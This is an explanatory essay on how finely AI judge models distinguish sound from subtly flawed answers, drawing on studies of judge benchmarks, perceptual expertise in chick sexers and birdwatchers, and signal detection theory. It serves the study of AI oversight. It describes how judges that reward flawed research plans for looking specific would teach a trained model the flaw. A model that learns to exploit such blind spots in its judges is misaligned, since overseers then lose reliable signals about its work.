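# Measuring whether AI judges can see the fine distinctions experts care about

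## What does it mean for an AI judge to tell two answers apart?

A judge model, or AI judge, is an AI model that scores, ranks or accepts outputs, usually from another AI model. Most judges are general-purpose language models. A developer puts the question, the answer and some grading instructions into a prompt, and the model returns a score or verdict, often with reasons. Researchers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which mostly count words shared with a reference text, miss much of what makes an answer good. A judge becomes an overseer when developers use its verdicts to train or check another model.

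In an invented example, two plans for a machine-learning experiment differ in only one respect. Both train an image classifier, compare it with the same rival method and report accuracy on the same held-out test images. The careful plan chooses its settings, such as the learning rate, on a separate validation set. The leaky plan tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on the test images themselves. An expert rejects the leaky plan at once, because the test images are meant to stand in for new data, and using them to choose settings tends to inflate the test score.

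A judge model now scores each plan 8 out of 10. Either score might look reasonable on its own, since both plans are clear and detailed. Together, the scores show that the judge did not detect the one difference that mattered.

A judge's resolution is the smallest difference of a given kind that it can reliably detect. Size here means how much the text of the two answers differs, which can be very little. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) built test pairs by planting one methodological flaw in experiment plans drawn from published papers. The median plan is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or about twenty words.

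### Where the verdicts go

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier survey's division of the uses of judges into measuring performance, improving models and producing data. Most of the interest in resolution comes from three particular jobs.

AI judges are used to grade benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave judges 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions, along with a model's answer and the verified answer, and asked whether the model's answer was correct. This task is fairly easy because the prompt includes the answer key. Research plans have no answer key, and a research-planning benchmark that relied on the judge described above would rank a model that writes leaky plans equally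 with one that writes careful plans.

Developers also use judges for best-of-n selection, in which a model drafts several answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 if it had picked the best answer.

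The third job is supplying rewards for training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common arrangement for open-ended tasks in which a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a judge assesses each, and the system combines the verdicts into one number. With ten equally weighted criteria and eight met, the reward is 0.8. The two plans both get 0.8 if no criterion covers the use of test data, or if one does and the judge marks it as met for both.

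The effect on training depends on the method. In the widely used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Each of the six is 0.125 above the average of 0.675, so if the careful plan and the leaky plan are among them, training reinforces both equally. Of the 28 possible pairs in this group, 15 are tied, and the reward carries no information about which response in a tied pair is better. If all eight responses tie, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the judge's scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result,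 that adding a constant judge score to another reward does not change the ranking within a group.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training can tolerate a good deal of random error in its rewards. A noisy judge that favours the careful plan slightly more often than the leaky one still pushes the model in the right direction over thousands of examples. But if a judge gives both plans 8 every time, more examples won't produce a preference for the careful one. The model could still learn to avoid test-set tuning if the judge rewarded some other feature that happened to go along with avoiding it, but such a coincidence can also favour the flawed plan. Ebadian and colleagues found judges favouring flawed plans because they looked more specific or more conventional, and training on such rewards would teach the model the flaw.

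### Scores, choices and ties

The judge in the example used pointwise judging, which means it scored one answer at a time. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers together and picks the better one. A pointwise tie is two equal scores, while a pairwise tie is a separate verdict that some prompts allow and others forbid.

A judge that gives two answers the same pointwise score may still be able to see the difference between them. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 60% of the pairs, while the direct comparison tied on 4%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison nearly always picked one, and 78.5% of those picks were right. Scoring the answers separately had therefore lost information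 that the model could extract.

Forcing a judge to choose can also create a distinction that isn't there. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two older OpenAI models fifty times on each of 29 pairs of good answers. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. When made to choose between the answers, the judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for the pair. Yagubyan had no reference labels showing which answer was better, so the study cannot separate faint but real preferences from noise. Landesberg's result is stronger evidence because Landesberg checked the choices against a reference.

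Pairwise judging is subject to position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to show each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Ebadian and colleagues then compute two figures. Per-order accuracy counts each showing separately, so random guessing scores 50%. Both-orders accuracy gives credit for a pair only if the judge picks the sound plan both times, so random guessing scores ½ × ½, or 25%. A judge that always picks the first plan is right on exactly one showing of each pair, so it scores 50% per order and zero on both orders.

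Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 66% when each order was counted separately and 43% when it had to be right in both orders. A pair that it got right in only one order earns half credit on the first measure and none on the second, so the 23-point gap means that the model's verdict depended on the order in about 46% of pairs. It chose the flawed plan both times in only about 11%.

In practice, a human or AI reviewer usually has a single plan to judge, with no near-identical version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues treat pointwise scoring, where the judge scores one answer on its own, as the harder test and the one closer to practice. Every model they tried did worse on it than on pairwise comparison, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

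### Four things that resemble resolution

Developers most often report a judge's average agreement with people. This average can be high even when the judge's resolution is poor, because most items are easy. For example, if 900 of 1,000 pairs have an obvious winner and the other 100 depend on a subtle difference, a judge that gets 99% of the obvious pairs right and guesses at random on the rest scores 94.1%.

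Real data can follow much the same pattern. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 judge designs, made by combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 exam answers, at least 90% agreed on another 124, and fewer than 90% agreed on the remaining 47. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, but a judge that guessed on those 47 and matched the labels on the other 553 would have scored 96.1%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' majority verdict as the correct label for the 553 answers, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct.

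Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels record which chatbot answer people preferred, Llama 3.3 70B matched the human choice 84.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 84.8% of the time. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same two models scored 66.4% and 95.6%. Part of that gulf comes from the change of subject, from preference to correctness. Still, nobody looking at the MT-Bench figures would have guessed that it was there. (Some raw agreement is also luck, which chance-corrected statistics try to remove.)

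The same thing happens when a judge has to choose among answers to one prompt. In Landesberg's main data set of 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts draw good answers from every model and others draw poor ones, and the judge detected this difference fairly well. When it had to pick the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice.

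*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues against making too much of close pairs. The study had small judge models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated, and found that position bias was concentrated in pairs with close human ratings. When the order of the two school texts was swapped, Gemma-3-12B kept its verdict on 57% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. These reversals did little harm to the overall ranking. Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdicts very often, yet its final ranking of the school texts agreed with the teachers' about as well as a much more consistent model's did. Brocai and Becker are right that errors on close pairs matter little to someone who wants an overall ranking. But they define close pairs by quality, while the careful plan and the leaky plan are close only in wording. An expert would see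 a large difference in quality between the two plans, so by Brocai and Becker's own account, a judge that ties them is making the more harmful kind of error.

Consistency on repeated runs is another stand-in for the ability to tell answers apart, but a weak one. The judge that gives both plans an 8 today will very likely do so again tomorrow. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest repeatability of any judge (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and the largest position bias. Some consistency is still necessary, since a verdict that changes at random from run to run cannot separate two answers in a single call.

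Freedom from bias doesn't show that a judge can tell answers apart either. A judge that scores every plan 8 has no position bias and no preference for long answers, but it can't distinguish a good plan from a bad one. Norman and colleagues report a milder case, in which GPT-5.4-mini showed far less position bias than DeepSeek V3.2 on MT-Bench but picked the correct answer on JudgeBench less often (69.6% against 79.1%). Ignoring irrelevant differences and responding to relevant ones are separate properties, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that neither puts a bound on the other.

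A model that can do a task can't always judge it well. *S2J* (2025) reports that models with stronger problem-solving skills judge better, but also that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve themselves. So a model might write a plan with a proper validation set every time and still give the leaky plan an 8. Checking isn't always easier than doing, either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which the ability to generate exceeded the ability to verify.

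### Which difference, and which setup

A judge's resolution is always specific to a kind of difference. Ebadian and colleagues sort their planted flaws into eight categories. Data leakage, which includes test-set tuning, makes up 2.8% of the 1,858 pairs, or about fifty. A judge could miss every one of them and lose less than three points on the overall score. Strength on one data set also doesn't carry over to the next. When *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges on three data sets, a different model came first on each.

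A model's ability to tell two answers apart also depends on the prompt, scale and format it is used with. Ebadian and colleagues found only weak correlations, between 0.17 and 0.26, between which pairs of plans a model judged correctly when comparing them directly and which it judged correctly when scoring each plan separately. Telling the model that one of the two plans contained a flaw raised accuracy on the harder pairs. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point range.

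Changing a judge's prompt or model can change which errors it makes while barely affecting its accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from accepting wrong answers. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, with little change in accuracy. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ in their errors, with one mostly accepting wrong answers and the other mostly rejecting correct ones. For this reason, signal detection theory has separate measures for how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones (d-prime) and how readily it objects (the criterion).

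A single number therefore can't describe a judge's resolution. A usable claim has to state how often a given model, with a given prompt, scores the careful plan above its leaky counterpart when it rates each plan separately from 0 to 100.

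## What do experts see that others miss?

An expert who rejects the leaky plan at once has usually read many plans and knows where to look. Psychologists have studied this kind of skill mostly in vision, where an experimenter controls what people look at and usually knows the right answer. They call the basic process perceptual learning, in which people learn through practice to notice features they previously missed.

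Some of the change happens early in the visual system. The Brains Blog's *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* describes an experiment in which Furmanski, Schluppeck and Engel trained people to detect a faint pattern set at 45 degrees. Brain scans after the training showed a stronger response in the primary visual cortex, but only to the practised pattern. Simple learning like this tends to be very narrow. A birdwatcher's skill, by contrast, carries over to birds in new poses and new places. *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise* (Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg, 2005) calls this perceptual expertise and treats it as a separate kind of learning that takes much longer to build.

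### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to know which chicks are female before they pay to feed the males, but outward signs such as the comb take about a month to appear. Professional chick sexers can tell on the first day. They open the chick's vent and look at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar report that experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. The five sexers they interviewed needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best.

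Outsiders can barely see the difference between male and female chicks. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost twenty years over a published figure of the two without working out what separated them. Biederman and a colleague then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked Carlson to circle the part that mattered in each picture. Inside the circles they found a simple difference in shape. The bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or curves inwards in females.

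To test how much of the skill this contrast could explain, they asked 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks to judge the figure's 18 pictures. Half then spent about a minute with an instruction sheet explaining where to find the bead and what shape to look for, and judged the same pictures again in a new order. Their average accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half judged the pictures twice without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%, so a second look alone did not help.

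The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. Those pictures came from a figure meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape, so the result doesn't mean that a minute's reading beats decades of work.

 

The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. Before the instruction, the novices' and professionals' accuracy on individual pictures had a correlation of only 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, so the two groups were mostly getting the same pictures wrong.

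Philosophers and psychologists also know chick sexing because sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey thinks such experts do rely on particular features but can't observe themselves doing it, and compares them to skilled readers. Readers seem to turn letters into sounds without noticing, even though most feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. When experimenters asked people whether a word on a screen named a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose".

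Biederman and Shiffrar's interviews suggest that the sexers could explain more of their skill than the legend implies. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, when they sexed live birds and an expert checked their answers. With the right questions, at least part of this apparently wordless skill could be put on one sheet of paper.

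The sheet did not cover the whole job. The shape of the bead is hard to make out in rare configurations, and the sexers spoke of matching chicks to "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex. Learning the rare types took several of the extra years. They mattered because one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. Some rules for judging research plans are as short as the bead rule. For example, "check whether the plan chooses its settings on the test images" would catch the leaky plan. But the chick study gives no reason to think that every expert distinction has such a rule.

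### Animal, bird, sparrow

A sparrow is also a bird and an animal. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that most people categorise an object first at one of these levels, called the basic level. *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) explains that members of a basic-level category, such as birds, dogs or chairs, look like one another and unlike members of neighbouring categories. Members of a superordinate category, such as animals or furniture, share few visible features. Members of a subordinate category, such as sparrows or beagles, have nearly the same outline as members of neighbouring categories and differ from them in detail. Most people name a picture at the basic level and are quickest to confirm a label at that level.

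Rosch noticed one exception, an aircraft mechanic who listed far more features of aeroplanes than other participants did. In 1991 Tanaka and Taylor followed this up with birdwatchers and dog experts with at least ten years' experience. Everyone saw pictures of both birds and dogs, so each person was an expert on one set and a novice on the other. Outside their field, participants used the basic-level name, such as "bird", 76% of the time. Within it, bird experts used the subordinate name, such as "robin", 74% of the time and dog experts 40%, perhaps because many dog experts specialise in one breed. In a timed test, experts confirmed subordinate names as fast as basic-level ones. Shen, Mack and Palmeri's *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* (2014) found the same pattern online with 23 bird experts.

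At the basic level, the experts were no faster than the novices, so a test with only "bird or dog?" questions would have missed their expertise. Easy pairs can hide a judge's poor resolution in the same way.

### Equal exposure, different labels

Bird experts have seen more birds than other people and have spent years naming them. Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg separated the effects of seeing birds from the effects of naming them. Over six days, 21 students saw ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird equally often. About half learned to name each species of owl but called every wading bird a "wading bird", and the rest did the reverse.

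Before and after training, the students saw pairs of pictures in quick succession and said whether both showed the same species. Matching pairs were two different photographs of one species, and non-matching pairs showed two species from the same family. The scores below are in d-prime, where zero means guessing.

| Pictures in the test | Species labels | Family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, before training | 1.87 | 1.66 |
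| Training pictures, after training | 4.13 | 2.21 |
| New pictures of the trained wading birds | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| New pictures of the trained owls | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| New species of wading bird | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| New species of owl | 1.90 | 1.67 |

Seeing birds labeled only by family improved students' scores about a quarter as much as seeing them labeled by species. Much of that smaller gain may have come from familiarity with particular photographs, since scores on new pictures were close to where the students had started. Species labels helped with new pictures and, for wading birds, with species the students had never seen. For new owl species, the difference was too small to be reliable. Species labels probably helped more because a student has to learn what distinguishes an eastern screech owl from other owls to name it, but not to answer "owl".

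AI models show a similar effect. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and their training usually includes a stage that links image features to text, using captions that are often much less specific than the pictures. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a simple classifier could separate 200 kinds of bird using the image features of one such model, LLaVA. The classifier scored 79.8% before the linking stage and 73.2% after it. With captions that better matched the detail in the pictures, it scored 75.1%, recovering a little under a third of the loss.

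Detailed feedback can help a model make fine distinctions well. In *TaxonRL*, Von Klinski and Schall (2026) rewarded a model for working through species, genus and family before answering. It reached 91.7% on a set of difficult bird comparisons, against 77.3% for people. None of these experiments trained a judge of research plans, but they suggest that a judge trained on thousands of plans marked only "good" or "bad" could miss finer distinctions, like the students who learned "wading bird".

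### How finely do vision models see?

Fine-grained image classification is the computer science term for sorting images into subordinate categories. *Birdsnap* (2014), which introduced an online guide to 500 North American bird species, cited evidence that the best systems of the time did well at the basic level but often confused subcategories. CUB-200-2011, one of the field's standard data sets, has 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

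Yu and colleagues tested how well InternVL3, an open vision-language model from 2025, distinguishes between broad and fine categories. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the right class (bird or insect, for example) 99.8% of the time. When the options came from different genera, such as albatross and gull, it scored 90.8%. When they were species of the same genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, it scored 61.2%. On true/false questions about such species, it scored 62.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash also became less accurate as the categories became finer.

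*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on naming organisms in pictures without a list of options. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum, one of the broadest divisions of life, to 24.7% for the genus and 12.3% for the full scientific name. Half the pictures showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a model that always answered "Chordata" would have scored 50% on phylum. The best of the 18 models got 26.9% of scientific names right. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, got 54.4%, but it chose from a fixed list and had trained on the collection that the pictures came from.

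Rayeed and colleagues conclude that larger models improve mostly on coarse categories. From 8 billion to 38 billion parameters, InternVL3 gained 18.7 points at the class level and 6.5 points on scientific names. But relative to its starting scores, it improved more on scientific names, so the evidence is mixed. The study did not test proprietary models or step-by-step reasoning, and the best current models may do considerably better.

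A model can pick up a difference and still give the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that a simple classifier using Qwen3-VL's image features was right 96% of the time on a set of aerial images of aircraft, while the model's own multiple-choice answers were right 71% of the time. The features separated the aircraft types, but the model often failed to connect those types to the right names. A judge of written work could fail similarly, by detecting an unusual step in a plan without identifying it as a flaw.

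### Lessons for testing judges

The wrong options in a test should be ones that a non-expert would confuse with the right one. When Rayeed and colleagues gave models four common names to choose from, average accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 3.9% when the models had to supply the name. But they drew the wrong options at random from the same class, so a sparrow might have appeared alongside an owl and a heron. Yu and colleagues' same-genus questions are a better test of fine discrimination. For research plans, the closest equivalent is a minimal pair, in which one plan is a copy of the other with a single flaw deliberately added.

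Options that are easy to confuse can also expose a model that relies on the wrong feature. Rayeed and colleagues showed models two photographs and asked whether they were of the same individual animal. In the hardest condition, photographs of different animals looked very similar, and photographs of the same animal looked different. Seventeen of the 18 models did worse than chance because they relied on overall resemblance instead of stripes or spots. A specialist model failed in the same way. The judges that preferred flawed research plans because the plans looked more specific made a similar mistake.

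Results should also be reported separately for each level of the category tree. Rayeed and colleagues give partial credit for near misses using Wu–Palmer similarity, which is 2 × (depth of the lowest category containing both answers) ÷ (depth of the model's answer + depth of the correct answer). If a kingdom has depth 1 and a species depth 7, the wrong species in the right genus scores 2 × 6 ÷ 14, or 0.86. This is useful for measuring how bad an error is, but a model that always got the genus right and the species wrong would still average 0.86. A test of judges could report separately how often they catch a plan that doesn't address the question, a plan with nothing to compare its method against, and a plan that tunes on the test images.

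Labels for the finest distinctions have to come from specialists. The photographs in the bird data set CUB-200-2011 came from searching the photo site Flickr for each species, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, filtered the results. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) reports that bird experts checked the whole set and found 494 wrong labels, a little over 4%. The experts also checked the original search results for 40 species and found that the workers had thrown out an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs. The workers were most likely to discard the hardest pictures, so their mistakes made the data set easier as well as less accurate.

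On a quiz with 37 possible answers, the combined vote of ten paid non-specialists was still wrong more than 30% of the time, and a single volunteer birdwatcher did better. Voting corrects random mistakes but not mistakes that most voters share. The paid non-specialists did as well as the volunteers at marking the parts of a bird's body, which takes no special knowledge.

Van Horn and colleagues found that a classifier's error rate rose surprisingly little when 5% to 15% of its training labels were wrong, provided that the training set was large enough. Errors in the test set were more serious. Yu and colleagues list a specialised classifier that scores 93.1% on CUB-200-2011. If about 4% of the test labels are wrong, they could account for more than half of that classifier's apparent mistakes. Label errors at that rate are far too few to explain InternVL3's 61%, but they are enough to make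 a comparison between two very good models unreliable.

Specialists need testing too. Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023) screened birdwatchers by testing whether they could tell if two birds were the same species or different ones (*A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*). The experts they kept had an average d-prime of 1.86, against 0.87 for novices. The researchers replaced two self-described experts who scored below 0.66. Even specialists who pass such a test may disagree with one another.

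### Where the analogy weakens

A chick's sex doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and sexers who disagreed about it could check by cutting the chick open. There is no similar check for whether a research plan is good. A researcher who plants a flaw in a plan knows where it is, but experts still have to judge how much it matters.

The evidence is also easier to find in a picture than in a plan. The bead is always in the same region, and a bulge is recognizable from almost any angle. A flaw in a plan may depend on two sentences several paragraphs apart, or on a missing step. The same words can be sound in one plan and a mistake in another. Splitting images at random into training and test sets is usually fine for unrelated photographs, but not for medical scans when several come from the same patient, because the model may then be tested on patients whose scans were in the training set. Spotting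 such flaws takes reasoning and background knowledge as well as a trained eye, so a model's score on identifying albatrosses is a poor guide to how well it will judge plans.

Judging a plan is in one respect easier to study than sexing chicks, because a reviewer can give reasons that another expert can check. A reviewer who rejects the leaky plan can point to the sentence about the test images and explain what is wrong with it, whereas a sexer who "just knew" that a chick was a cockerel had no reason to offer.

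## How is the smallest difference a judge can notice measured?

A judge model that checks research plans can pass a flawed plan or object to a sound one. A catch rate of 80% on flawed plans is therefore little use on its own, since a judge that objects to everything catches 100%. Psychologists had the same problem when they studied people listening for faint tones or searching X-rays of luggage for knives. They solved it with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily the observer reports a tone, a knife or a flaw.

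### Evidence and criterion

The theory assumes that an observer reduces each case to a single amount of evidence. For a judge of research plans, this is how suspicious the plan looks. Sound plans vary in how suspicious they look because some contain odd but valid steps, and flawed plans vary because some flaws stand out more than others. A graph of the evidence would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed plans further to the right. The observer sets a cut-off on this scale, called the criterion, and objects to every plan above it. Because the curves overlap, an observer using any criterion will accept some flawed plans or object to some sound ones.

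The hit rate H is the share of flawed plans above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound plans above it. A function called z turns each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Two formulas then recover the hidden quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

D-prime is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The Criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks is called c. A c of zero is neutral, and a positive c means the judge is biased against objecting.

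Suppose that two judges each see equal numbers of flawed and sound plans.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Sound plans flagged | 20% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| c | 0 | 0.88 |

Judge B looks worse because it misses half of the flawed plans. But it almost never objects to a sound plan, and it separates the two groups slightly better than A does. If B lowered its criterion to the midpoint, it would flag 81% of flawed plans and 19% of sound ones, and its accuracy would be slightly higher than A's. The accuracy ranking also depends on the share of plans that are flawed. If that share were below about 35%, B would be more accurate than A with no change in either judge.

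But the difference in d′ is tiny. With 100 flawed plans, 100 sound plans and independent errors, its standard error would be about 0.33, nearly five times the difference. A test of that size could show that B objects less readily, but it couldn't show that B is better at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

Real models differ in the same way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models decide whether to act. On one test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

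For judges that give scores, the equivalent of the criterion is how harshly they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, several models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. The harshest judge averaged 189 points below the human scores, and the most lenient averaged 30 points above. Correlation with human scores doesn't measure these differences in harshness, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

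### Moving the criterion

A developer who can read a judge's probabilities can move its criterion directly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, did this while training small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge gave each answer a probability of being correct, and the training rewarded answers above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Yue and Vance then raised the cut-off until that judge accepted 35%.

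For one of the trained models, this meant accepting only answers that the judge scored above 0.98. The judge therefore rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, a correct answer it had scored 0.96. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of such capitals on new questions, although it could name them before. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had not changed. Strictness alone does not explain the result. When Yue and Vance trained the same model with an answer key plus random rejections, so that it said "I don't know" about as often overall, it refused only half of those capitals. The judge gave lower scores to correct answers about former states than to those about present-day ones, so the stricter cut-off rejected more of them.

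Most developers change the prompt instead. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged the same items under strict and lenient wordings of a safety rule. Switching to the lenient wording changed 32% to 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". Ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones, as the theory predicts for items close to the criterion. But a prompt can also change what a model attends to, so these changes don't prove that only the criterion moved.

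### Choosing between two answers

A judge that compares two plans side by side needs no criterion, because it can simply reject whichever looks more suspicious. If it does this without bias, its accuracy follows from d′:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a share. The √2 appears because both plans contribute noise to the comparison. Judge A should pick the sound plan 88% of the time and Judge B 89%. A more general form of the result doesn't need bell curves. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. As *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains, the area under this curve equals the accuracy of an ideal observer choosing between two cases.

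The d′ formula assumes that the two bell curves have the same width and that the noise in the two plans is independent. Minimal pairs break the second assumption. If two plans share 98% of their text, an odd but valid step in one is also in the other, so its effect cancels out in the comparison. If half the variance in the evidence came from such shared features, Judge A's expected accuracy would rise from 88% to 95%.

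Position bias, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate d′. If Judge A leaned towards the first plan by one standard deviation of the difference in evidence, its average accuracy over both orders would fall from 88% to 78% with no change in d′. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose per-order accuracy on planted flaws was 66%, the formula would give a d′ of about 0.6. This is probably too low, because its verdict depended on the order in nearly half of the pairs.

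The formula also assumes that a judge uses the same evidence when it sees one plan as when it sees two. This is doubtful because judges' pairwise and pointwise successes on those plans correlate weakly. Measuring both kinds of judging is safer than calculating one from the other.

### The just-noticeable difference

A single d′ describes how well a judge detects differences of one size. To find the smallest difference the judge can detect, a tester varies the size of the difference and plots accuracy against size, producing a curve called the psychometric function. When the judge must choose between two answers, the curve starts at 50%, where the difference is too small to detect, and rises towards 100%.

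The just-noticeable difference is the size of difference at which the curve reaches a chosen level, here 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The choice of level is a convention and doesn't mark a sudden change in the judge's ability. Under the formula above, 75% corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. Many psychologists use a d′ of 1 instead, which gives 76%.

Suppose a good answer must meet five requirements and each missing one adds 0.5 to d′. A judge would then prefer the more complete answer 64% of the time when the answers differ by one requirement, 76% for two, 86% for three, 92% for four and 96% for five. The judge's just-noticeable difference would be slightly under two requirements.

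The same curve is harder to interpret when the judge sees one answer at a time and says whether it is flawed. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) shows how one level of sensitivity produces different curves under different criteria. With the paper's false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%, an equally sensitive observer would catch a flaw with a d′ of 1 in 17%, 39% and 77% of cases, respectively. A tester who reported "the size of flaw that the judge catches half the time" would therefore mostly be reporting the judge's criterion for calling an answer flawed. Testers can avoid this by including sound answers, measuring the false-alarm rate and finding the flaw size at which d′ reaches 1.

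Single-answer tests need fewer trials than forced-choice tests. In a forced choice, half of the answers to undetectable differences are right by luck, which makes the threshold harder to estimate. In Lesmes and colleagues' simulations of a yes-or-no task, about 25 trials gave a reasonable estimate of a threshold when a program chose each new stimulus based on earlier responses. This could matter for testing judges, since experts need time to write and check each flawed plan.

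Position bias can also distort a just-noticeable difference. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* notes that several studies have found biases in people's forced choices too.

### A ladder of missing requirements

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI judges. Dark current is the faint signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. For a judge, the equivalent of darkness is a pair of identical answers, so any verdict other than a tie is a false reading.

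Three older open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, judged pairs of answers and were allowed to call ties. Each called a tie in all 40 trials with identical passages of text. But Llama picked a winner in all 80 trials where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Averaging all 120 trials would have given Llama a false-preference rate of 67% and wrongly suggested that it had this problem with ordinary text.

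Identical answers are an easy test, because two real answers of equal quality nearly always differ in wording. Usami and colleagues therefore made 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama picked a winner every time and Qwen2.5-14B 99.2% of the time. In 58 of the 60 pairs, Llama chose the same position twice, whichever answer was there. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position twice in 32 pairs and the same answer twice in 27. Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner in 25.8% of trials and never chose the same answer in both orders. So the test with identical text had missed a very strong tendency in two of the models to pick winners between equal answers. (They were equal only according to the checklist, and a consistent preference might reflect some real difference in clarity.)

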